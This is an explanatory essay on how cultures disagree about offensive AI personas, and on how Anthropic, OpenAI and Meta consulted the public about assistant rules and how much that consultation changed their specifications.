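They then compared how well people agreed within a region and across regions, again on a chance-corrected scale with a maximum of 1. Raters from sub-Saharan Africa scored 0.14 among themselves and 0.10 with everyone else, the widest relative gap of any region. For China and its neighbours, both figures were 0.09. Region made some difference, but people from the same region still disagreed a great deal. Part of this disagreement was by design, because the team chose half of the comments from those that had divided earlier raters.

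Regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned a religion, a gender or a sexual orientation. For example, one comment blamed feminism for transgender athletes. Most raters from the Arab countries, North America, Latin America and Oceania called it offensive, while most from Western Europe, Africa, China's region and India's region did not. This split doesn't fit the usual picture of a liberal West and a conservative rest of the world, but it may be due to chance. Three people can decide a region's verdict, and if every rater had flipped a coin, the eight regions would have split four against four 27% of the time.

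*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) tested more directly whether differences between countries could be due to chance. It compared the agreement between English-speaking countries with the agreement between randomly formed groups of raters. Countries agreed less than the random groups did, by 2.62 standard deviations, so nationality had an effect beyond the ordinary differences between people. However, *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual* (2018), which collected 18,125 ratings from people in 50 countries, found clear differences between countries but larger ones between individuals.

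### How much of the disagreement lies between countries

None of these studies gives a single percentage for speech. The closest substitute is in *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"*, where Palikot, Haas and Kryś analysed answers from 87,882 people in 59 countries to the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs. They calculated how much of the variation in answers to each question lay between countries, and averaged the results by subject.

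| Subject | Variation between countries | Variation within countries |
|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% | 69% |
| Religion | 26% | 74% |
| Migration | 17% | 83% |
| The economy | 13% | 87% |
| Science and technology | 9% | 91% |

The figures for variation within countries include careless answers and other errors, so real disagreement is somewhat lower. The survey also asked what people believe, not what they would forbid others to say. Still, countries differ most on sexuality and religion, subjects on which a persona is also likely to offend someone, and even there most of the variation is among people in the same country.

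Small differences between countries on many questions can add up. In *PLURAL* (2026), a dataset for teaching models about values around the world, a classifier identified people's countries from their survey answers about 89% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But a person's country is still a poor guide to their opinion on a single question, such as whether a particular joke about a saint is acceptable.

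### Two communities with the same average

An average can hide the disagreement that matters most. Suppose 100 people in each of two communities rate a jester persona who mocks saints and prophets, from 1 (not offensive) to 5 (extremely offensive). (These figures are invented.)

| | Community A | Community B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | All 100 people give a 2 | 75 people give a 1 and 25 give a 5 |
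| Average | 2 | 2 |
| Median | 2 | 1 |
| People who find the jester extremely offensive | 0 | 25 |

A developer that blocked any character with an average rating above 3 would allow the jester in both communities. The average would not show that everyone in community A is only mildly offended, while in community B 25 people find him extremely offensive and 75 see nothing wrong with him. A warning label would probably be enough in community A. In community B, if the 25 belong to the faith he mocks, the rule would let their neighbours' indifference outweigh their objections. Using the median would be worse, because it would suggest that community B has no objection at all.

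The example also shows why the share of variation explained by country can mislead. The two communities have the same average rating, so community membership explains 0% of the variation in the ratings, yet a sensible developer would treat them differently.

Small panels can miss disagreement within a community. If three people are picked at random from community B, there is a 42% chance that none of them belong to the offended quarter. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports that most rating tasks use only three to five people per conversation. The team therefore collected far more ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. In one part of the project, 173 raters in the United States and India judged 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings for each. In the other, 123 Americans each judged the same 350 conversations,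 and the team discarded the ratings of 19 who had been careless.

Even with that many ratings, it was hard to tell which group's raters agreed with each other most. Latino raters did on one standard measure, and white raters did on two others. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a later project on AI images, asked people separately how harmful an image was to them and how harmful others would find it. This distinction is useful in community B, where some of the 75 might give the jester a 1 and still know that he would hurt their neighbours.

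For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues had 1,500 people born in 75 countries hold live conversations with 21 models in late 2023. Participants chose the subjects, many of them controversial, and rated each of up to four replies to their opening message. Beforehand, they had rated how important various qualities were in a model. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100, with little disagreement. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with answers spread widely on both sides.

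Kirk and colleagues used the American ratings to simulate what would happen if a small group chose one model for everybody. A group of 100 white people tended to pick a model that the whole population liked better than the one a representative group of 100 would have picked, but people who weren't white were worse off. Even the most popular of the four models on offer had only a 45% chance of being someone's favourite, so no model would have been most people's first choice. All the participants spoke English. They also talked about different subjects, so the study can't cleanly separate culture from topic.

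### Five points of conflict

*Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked 5,629 people in 13 countries whether AI should never represent some aspects of their culture. In India, 39% said yes and 39% said no. In Italy, 41% said yes and 32% said no, and in Brazil the figures were 28% and 40%. Religion came up in every country, and people who said yes often mentioned sacred texts, symbols and rituals. However, the harm that worried people most was inaccurate information, and a believer who objects to a garbled scripture might accept an accurate one. The survey is weaker evidence about deliberate mockery, such as an assistant playing a comedian who mocks a prophet, because that isn't a mistake that better training could fix.

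Surveys about insulting monarchs are the least useful, because in some countries an honest answer could be a crime. If nearly all Thais told a pollster that nobody should insult the king, a developer couldn't tell how many meant it. Praising a monarch can also offend people. King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo as his private property, and millions of people died there. A persona that celebrated his reign could upset Congolese users at least as much as a crude joke about a living king upsets royalists.

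Caste, the hereditary ranking of groups found mainly in South Asia, is easy for outsiders to overlook. When van Liemt and colleagues asked people to pick the three identities that mattered most to their culture, 12% in India and 11% in the United Arab Emirates included caste, compared with 4% overall. Of those who picked it, 65% also considered it sensitive for AI to depict. A panel of raters in Ohio might not recognise a caste insult. Adding Indian raters would help but wouldn't guarantee that the panel included Dalits, whom the caste system ranks lowest. Davani and colleagues had raters from the region that includes India but didn't compare castes, and van Liemt and colleagues ran their Indian survey in English, which most Indians don't speak.

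Sexuality divides countries more than any other subject in the World Values Survey analysis, and models seem to underestimate this. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compared models' moral scores with two international surveys and found that the models made countries look more alike than they are. In the surveys, sex before marriage was among the issues that divided countries most. An assistant with this fault might write a flirtatious character for an audience that would object to one.

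Wartime leaders raise a different problem, because the same person can be a hero in one country and a villain in another. Many British people remember Winston Churchill as the man who saved the country from Hitler. Many Indians blame him for his government's response to the Bengal famine of 1943, in which about three million people died. An AI that plays Churchill as a hero might suit a British lesson on 1940 but appal a class in Kolkata. Some people would rather keep painful history away from AI entirely. When van Liemt and colleagues surveyed people about what AI should never represent, some Germans named Hitler, some Americans named slavery, and some Indonesians named massacres. A ban on representing slavery would also stop an AI from playing a slaveholder in a history lesson.

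### Whose values the default reflects

In 2025, many models had very similar defaults. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between replies to everyday requests, such as requests for travel advice or help with writing. The replies varied in whether they were more secular or more traditional, and in whether they stressed self-expression or physical and economic security. For instance, a traditional reply to someone struggling with a loss might suggest turning to their faith for support, while a secular one might say that healing takes time.

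In all five countries, a substantial number of people preferred each combination of these values. The researchers, most of whom worked at Meta, then gave the same requests to 21 models. In English, nearly all the models' answers were secular and favoured self-expression, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. The models failed to reflect many Americans too, although this bias is commonly called Western or American.

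The models could express other values when asked. Averaged across models, a sample of four ordinary replies to a request included a traditional one only 15% of the time. When the team asked a model to write four replies "that represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. A user who wants a traditional adviser can therefore probably get one by asking, but the default remains secular.

The language of the question also affects the answer, as the 16-language test of political slant showed, though writing in a local language doesn't always remove a Western lean. Zhang and colleagues found a weaker secular lean in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models shifted towards tradition and security in Hindi. Two neighbours in Delhi could therefore get different moral advice from the same assistant if one writes in Hindi and the other in English.

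More recent models still perform unevenly across languages. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten leading models, which averaged 69.5% for cultural sensitivity in English but only 46–52% in French, Spanish, Japanese and German. Attempts to get harmful answers from them succeeded 34.5% of the time in English and 44–48% in the other four languages. The models' general skill in each language didn't explain the gaps. Someone who wants an assistant to respect French customs may do better to write to it in English, although the benchmark varies countries along with languages and can't separate the two effects.

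### Relativism, a shared minimum or regional defaults

Relativists about unacceptable speech hold that a persona can be wrong only by the standards of some community. A developer that accepted this would have no grounds for imposing Californian views of blasphemy on Pakistan. The rating studies don't prove relativism, since people can disagree about a question that has a right answer. The studies also make relativism harder to apply, because they find so much disagreement within each community.

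Reformers are also a problem for relativism. In 1927, B. R. Ambedkar, a Dalit leader who later helped write India's constitution, and his followers publicly burned the *Manusmriti*, an ancient Hindu text that sets out caste rules. If the standards of orthodox Hindus settled the matter, the protest was wrong, and an assistant should refuse to play Ambedkar defending it. A relativist could answer that Dalits were a community with their own standards, but relativism offers no way to decide whose standards apply when the two conflict.

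A shared minimum would forbid only what nearly all cultures condemn, and some evidence suggests that such a core exists. The University of Michigan's *More harm perceived globally regarding online harassment* (2023) reports that people in every country studied rated sharing sexual photos without consent as the most harmful kind of harassment. They agreed less about insults, which people outside the United States considered more harmful than U.S. respondents did, especially if the insults damaged a family's reputation. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues surveyed 1,696 internet users in eight countries and found that perceived severity rose in the same way everywhere, slowly at first and then steeply, as the content got worse.

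Hatred may also take similar forms in different cultures. *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (2026) compared online hate in Singapore's different languages, using a measure on which 0 means no difference. The groups that people attacked differed most, at 0.25, while the moral themes differed by 0.08 and the emotions by 0.07. A worldwide rule against portraying any group as filth or traitors should therefore work better across cultures than a list of protected groups written in one country.

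But a shared minimum would probably forbid a character who urges listeners to kill their neighbours and leave most of the difficult personas undecided, including the jester, the king's critic and the heroic Churchill. It can also fail the people who most need protection. If many people in some countries see nothing wrong with abusing gay people, a rule that requires nearly universal agreement won't forbid that abuse anywhere. A developer can avoid this by basing the minimum on human rights instead of opinion, but it can then no longer claim that everyone already agrees.

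Regional defaults would let an assistant start from local norms and behave differently in Lagos and Lyon. They make most sense where countries differ, and countries don't differ on every feature of a persona. *CompanionSim* (2026), one of the few cross-country studies of how assistants present themselves, tested companion-like behaviour on people in four countries, including Nigeria and the United Kingdom. Nigerians gave higher ratings overall, but the behaviour changed people's ratings by similar amounts in all four countries.

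Choosing a default can be hard even for one country, such as Malaysia. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported the privileges reserved for Malays and indigenous groups, and 48% preferred equal treatment regardless of race and religion. Among young Malays, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of young people in the eastern states on Borneo preferred equal treatment. A "Malaysian" default that favoured either position would conflict with the views of about half the young people surveyed.

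Chua and colleagues had 20 Malaysians judge replies to 107 requests on locally sensitive subjects. Three participants judged the three replies to each request and could accept any number of them. For 79% of the requests, at least two replies won majority approval. The researchers take this as evidence that several culturally grounded answers can be valid at once. However, participants accepted 65% of all the replies, and at that rate, random choices would have produced the same pattern for about 80% of requests. People often accept more than one answer, which is a reason not to train a model to prefer a single one, but the result doesn't show that their choices followed cultural lines.

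A society's most powerful members, such as its government, clergy, older men or largest ethnic group, often determine what counts as "local culture". Researchers can reinforce this without meaning to. To test models in India, Brazil and Japan, *PLURAL* asked people which reply was more typical of values commonly held in their country, not which one they agreed with. A Dalit participant could correctly pick a reply that reflects upper-caste values she has opposed all her life. Davani and colleagues warn against turning their regional results into policy, because a group that finds more content offensive shouldn't necessarily get different rules.

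Letting people change the setting would help, as with the Catholic school's default. But a gay teenager in a conservative country would have to know that he can ask for an adviser who doesn't treat his feelings as a sin, and if he shares a phone with his family, they could see the request and realize he is gay.

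## What happened when companies asked the public

Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each asked a thousand or more people how an assistant should behave. All three companies made the final decision themselves, but they differed in how much they let participants write, vote on or see.

### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways of governing technology, asked about 1,000 Americans to draft rules for a chatbot. The participants used Polis, a platform where people vote on each other's short statements. They added 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of 34 per person.

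The organisers removed duplicates and unusable statements, then kept those with broad support in both of the opinion groups that the software found. They reworded the remaining statements, changing "The AI should" to "Choose the response that", to suit Anthropic's training method, in which a model compares two answers against a written principle and learns from its own choices. Apart from this editing, the public's statements were used directly in training, which no later exercise has allowed.

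Anthropic judged that the public's constitution and its own in-house one shared about half of their ideas and values. The public's put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and access for disabled people, and it described good behaviour more often than it prohibited bad behaviour.

Neither group liked the statement that the AI should be an ordained minister, so it was rejected. That suggests people didn't want the assistant's own voice to be a preacher's, but it doesn't settle whether the assistant may play one. The groups disagreed about two other statements, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty first, so those were also rejected. Leaving out both avoided imposing either view, but it left the public constitution without guidance on a question that divides many political outlooks.

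*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) compares two small models that Anthropic trained, one on the public's principles and the other on the company's own. The two were equally good at language and maths, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, including age, disability and religion. On contentious requests, it tended to reframe the subject positively instead of refusing.

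However, the two models showed about the same political leanings on a test based on opinion surveys, even though one had been trained on the public's request for more impartiality. The experiment was small and used old models, but it suggests that a rule the public writes may not have the effect the public wants.

Anthropic never released the model trained on the public's principles as Claude. When it launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the 2023 exercise, on respect for disability rights. That is the only confirmed change the exercise made to a released Claude. The January 2026 constitution is a new document, written mostly in prose. Anthropic says outside experts and Claude models commented on it, but doesn't credit the 2023 exercise, and there is no clear sign that the new text drew on it.

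### Grants and forums

OpenAI began in May 2023 by offering outside teams ten grants of $100,000 each to design experiments in democratic decisions about AI. One of its suggested questions was whether an assistant's default persona should resemble the median person in the world, in the user's country or in the user's demographic group. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. OpenAI said from the start that the results would not bind it, at least for the time being.

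One of the ten projects let people vote on finished rules. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), Konya, Schirch and colleagues held online discussions with Americans, used GPT-4 to turn points of agreement into draft guidelines, and had experts and members of the public revise the drafts before a final vote. They did this for medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. Between 75% and 81% of people supported the guidelines, and support was at least 70% in every group they checked, including both parties' voters. Each round took about two weeks, involved more than 1,500 people and cost around $10,000, so expense is a weak reason for a company not to put its final text to participants.

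OpenAI set up its own team for this work in January 2024. When it released a new edition of the Model Spec in February 2025, OpenAI said that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had "directly informed some modifications" but did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

In October 2023, Meta ran a deliberative forum with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab for 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants read briefings, talked in small groups, questioned experts and answered the same survey before and after. Most participants in each country thought it was acceptable for chatbots to be human-like, and to use past conversations to improve their replies, as long as people were told. A second forum, on AI agents, included people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey.

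The first forum dealt directly with personas, and its participants had more time to think than Anthropic's voters. But they gave opinions on broad proposals, and Meta could use those opinions as it liked. In August 2025, Reuters revealed that Meta's internal standards had allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the standards were genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. The standards had been secret, so the public couldn't object to the rule before then.

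### A thousand people rank OpenAI's answers

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) starts from the principle that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and the rest in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, Kenya, India and Japan. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

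Participants ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 invented requests on sensitive subjects. They also explained their rankings, scored ready-made criteria for a good answer and could write their own. They did this without reading the Model Spec.

OpenAI then had a model, the "Model Spec Ranker", rank the same answers by applying the Spec. When GPT-5 Thinking did the ranking, people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Four answers make six pairs, so if OpenAI was counting pairs, the model and a typical participant put about five of them in the same order. Random rankings would agree on three on average. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and admitting uncertainty. People and the model disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

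The 80% may partly reflect the model that ranked the answers, not just public approval of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affects how it interprets the Spec. Such a model could pick the answer people like even where the Spec gives little guidance. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec would show how much the Spec adds. The Spec is also vague enough to support different rankings. For example, the rule that the model should generally argue for any point on the opinion spectrum doesn't specify how fierce the argument may be.

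OpenAI also chose what the requests were about. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later account of the same data, lists twelve parts of the February 2025 Spec that the researchers used to generate the requests. These include presenting perspectives from across the opinion spectrum and not helping with targeted political manipulation, but none covers playing characters. The study is therefore fairly good evidence about ideological voices but weak evidence about villain or companion personas.

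The study also can't show much about how countries differ on a given request, because after the researchers cleaned the data, about 17 people had contributed to each request, fewer than one for each of the 19 countries.

### From rankings to rules

OpenAI tried two methods of turning the rankings into proposals. In the automated one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements between participants and the ranker, then suggested changes to the Spec. The ranker applied each new version, and changes were kept if they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher wrote proposals after reading the responses, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them.

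The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want an assistant to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But a researcher can't read the responses of a million people, so OpenAI expects to need automation as it consults more widely.

Both methods require inferring a general rule from particular answers. Suppose most people prefer a calm reply about a president to a furious one. They might want the assistant to be calm about all politicians, or only about presidents, or they might just have found the furious reply badly written. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether its proposed rules matched what they had meant.

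Staff then reviewed the proposals, considering the public's preferences along with OpenAI's safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks that wouldn't show up in a single conversation. A change was less likely to be adopted if it affected a rule higher in the chain of command, so the public had the least influence over the rules that users and operators can't override.

Outsiders have no vote in OpenAI's ordinary process for changing its Model Spec. Any employee can propose a change, and OpenAI says a broad set of staff from different departments approves the final text. It counts public feedback as one source of updates, alongside internal testing, policy changes and new products.

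### What OpenAI adopted and refused

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) quotes one change that OpenAI adopted. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content" as long as it didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new version allowed content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience" on the same condition, and added that this applied regardless of which politician, party or campaign the content was about. OpenAI did not adopt two other requests that had public support.

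| Proposal | Decision in August 2025 | Reason | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed, including about a named politician or party | Adopted | It clarified the existing rule | The October 2026 edition still lets the model take a side on request |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular audiences | Refused | It could enable individual political targeting on a large scale | The red line against targeted manipulation is unchanged in October 2026 |
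| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI agreed in principle but wanted more research and safeguards | The October 2025 edition still barred it in most contexts |

The adopted change matters for a party loyalist persona because it confirms that a user can ask for a rousing speech for a real party, as long as the speech is for a general audience. This doesn't extend to a version aimed at anxious young mothers in one district. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* separately bans individualised or segmented campaign messages for distribution, even if a person reviews them first.

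Two examples in the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* also match subjects from the study. In one, the model should respond supportively to indirect signs of suicidal thinking. In the other, a user asks for a paragraph arguing that "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people is harmful, and refusing counts as a violation. The second example involves criticism of pseudoscience, a subject on which participants and the ranker had disagreed. Neither example comes with an explanation of its origin, so the match suggests but doesn't prove that the public caused the change.

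Tracing anything into the reorganised October 2026 edition is harder. Mowshowitz found that little had changed in practice, so the permission for broad political speech probably remains in some form.

Demand for erotica predated the study. OpenAI notes that many users and operators had supported a "grown-up mode" since the first Spec in May 2024. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that verified adults would get erotica that December, but the company then postponed it. The October 2026 edition came more than two years after the first, and Constantin's report on it mentions no change to the ban.

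### The reasons behind the rankings

A ranking doesn't show why someone preferred an answer. In January 2026, Hitzig and colleagues released CoVal, a dataset of about 15,000 criteria that participants had scored or written for 986 requests. For each request, each participant rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add and rate their own.

The full dataset keeps criteria that conflict. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral and religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include the Islamic context. A shorter version, CoVal-core, keeps up to four highly rated criteria per request that are meant to be compatible. Language models helped write and select these, and people reviewed the results.

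Researchers can use the full dataset to score a new answer. Each criterion that the answer meets contributes

contribution = r × n^(1/4)

where r is the criterion's average rating and n is the number of people who rated it. They add up the contributions and divide by the highest total that any answer could get. Suppose a user asks whether a universal basic income would help the economy, and people have rated four criteria. (The ratings are invented.)

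| Criterion | Average rating | Raters | Contribution if met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give arguments on both sides | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Cite real trials | 6 | 16 | 12 |
| Explain where the idea came from | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Take a clear side | −4 | 16 | −8 |

A balanced answer that cites trials scores 28 out of a possible 38, or 0.74. If it also took a side, it would score 20, or 0.53. Sixteen times as many raters only doubles a criterion's weight, so the person who wrote the third criterion would outweigh sixteen people who gave another one an average of 4. The score also describes what people want when nobody has asked for an argument, so it would be a poor way to judge a speech that a user had requested in a socialist's voice.

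Hitzig and colleagues tested the criteria on 982 people, 685 from the original study and 297 new ones, with new answers to 140 of the requests. When the scores of two answers differed, a participant preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores were better at predicting the crowd's combined ranking than individual preferences. They predicted that ranking moderately well, putting about 75% of pairs in the right order.

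CoVal-core has a more serious problem for people with minority views. One request reads, in part, "need to talk to my child about our beliefs on being gay". The core criteria require the assistant to avoid personal opinions and also to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. For a parent whose religion teaches otherwise, that affirmation is a moral judgement, which the rule against personal opinions seems to exclude. GPT-5 Thinking still got credit for meeting both criteria with a reply that included sample wording for affirming families and for traditional ones.

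Hitzig and colleagues accept that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among participants. They also stress that the criteria are the participants' views, not OpenAI's, and sensibly recommend the CoVal dataset mainly for research and for diagnosing how models behave. Used this way, CoVal shows OpenAI where its models depart from the public's preferences but doesn't oblige the company to act.

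OpenAI has since gone back to a simpler form of consultation. Constantin reports that it asked the public where they disagree with the balance struck in the October 2026 edition of the Spec. This time people can comment on the actual rules, but according to Newsroom America, the company still describes writing the Spec and setting its boundaries as its own job.

### Consultation and legitimacy

In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), the planner Sherry Arnstein ranked ways of involving residents in decisions about their cities, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She placed consultation in the middle, among the forms she called tokenism, because people could speak but had no assurance that anyone would act on what they said. On Ovadya and colleagues' scale, all these company exercises inform decisions rather than make them.

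This gives critics a strong case against calling the exercises democratic. OpenAI's participants judged sample answers, but they never saw the rules drawn from their judgments and couldn't overrule the staff who reviewed the proposals. Anthropic's participants did vote on rules, but the company then trained its commercial models on a different set. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) notes that the provider kept final authority. A company that cites the public's involvement as a reason to accept its rules is claiming authority that the participants had no power to give.

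OpenAI says that a key goal of the work is to increase legitimacy, but that a process with many automated steps may not provide enough of it because people find those steps hard to interpret. It also lists as limits the small sample, the English requirement, the requests it had picked in advance and the lack of a final check with participants. The sample answers predate a change in how its models handle risky requests. OpenAI mostly set aside disagreements among participants because it was looking for preferences they shared.

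It also helps the company's defence that participants judged each answer by itself, without weighing what would happen if the assistant gave similar answers to everyone. A single leaflet tailored to nurses may reasonably seem harmless, but whoever sets the rule also has to consider a campaign that sends a different leaflet to each of a million voters. People outside the study would bear much of that risk, and a company that followed the participants' ranking would have neglected them.

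That is a good reason to reject this study's result, but a weaker reason for OpenAI to make the final decision, because it could have explained the risk to participants and asked again. Meta's forum gave people briefings and access to experts, and the grant project with Konya and colleagues let people vote after the drafting. A panel that had heard the case against tailored messages might have chosen to refuse them itself.

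Defenders of consultation can argue that it improves the rules without claiming that it confers authority. Parliamentary committees take evidence from people who have no vote on the bill, and that evidence often improves the bill. A disabled participant may notice something the staff missed, such as a plain-language rule that doesn't cover screen readers. Anthropic's disability principle is probably such an improvement, and it would be odd to reject it because the participants couldn't force the company to adopt it.

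Some forms of advice have more power than others, though. American federal agencies must respond to significant comments on the rules they propose, and a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored them. Commenters don't make the decision, but they can force the agency to give reasons. OpenAI deserves credit for giving reasons when it refused two popular proposals, but nobody could have forced it to do so or appealed the refusals.

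### What would show that the public had real force

The share of proposals that a company adopts is a poor measure of the public's influence. Suppose a panel objects to 20 rules, and the staff had already planned to change 12 of them. The company could change those 12, keep the other 8 and report that it had accepted 60% of the panel's objections, even though the panel had changed nothing. A better test of the panel's influence is whether the company changes any of the 8 rules that its staff wanted to keep.

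There is little evidence so far that public input has led a company to adopt a policy it opposed. OpenAI's political change clarified an existing permission, and the company had favoured erotica for adults before it asked the public. The only clear conflict between the public's views and OpenAI's policy was over tailored political content, and OpenAI kept its policy. The examples on suicidal thinking and conversion therapy may show public influence, but there is no evidence that OpenAI had opposed either.

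A company could run a more convincing test on a persona rule it cares about, such as one it wants because letting operators set permanent partisan characters would bring in campaign customers. It would publish its preferred wording and reasons before consulting anyone. A panel drawn by lot would then hear the arguments, including those about mass persuasion, and vote on the exact text. The company would commit in advance to either adopting the panel's version or vetoing it and publishing its reasons.

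If the panel voted for a stricter rule and the company adopted it despite losing customers over it, that would be good evidence that the panel had power over the company's rules. Outsiders would also need to check that the models had changed, since Anthropic's experiment shows that a new principle may not shift a model's politics. The rule would then have to remain in the specification after its next rewrite, unless a panel with the same powers agreed to remove it.
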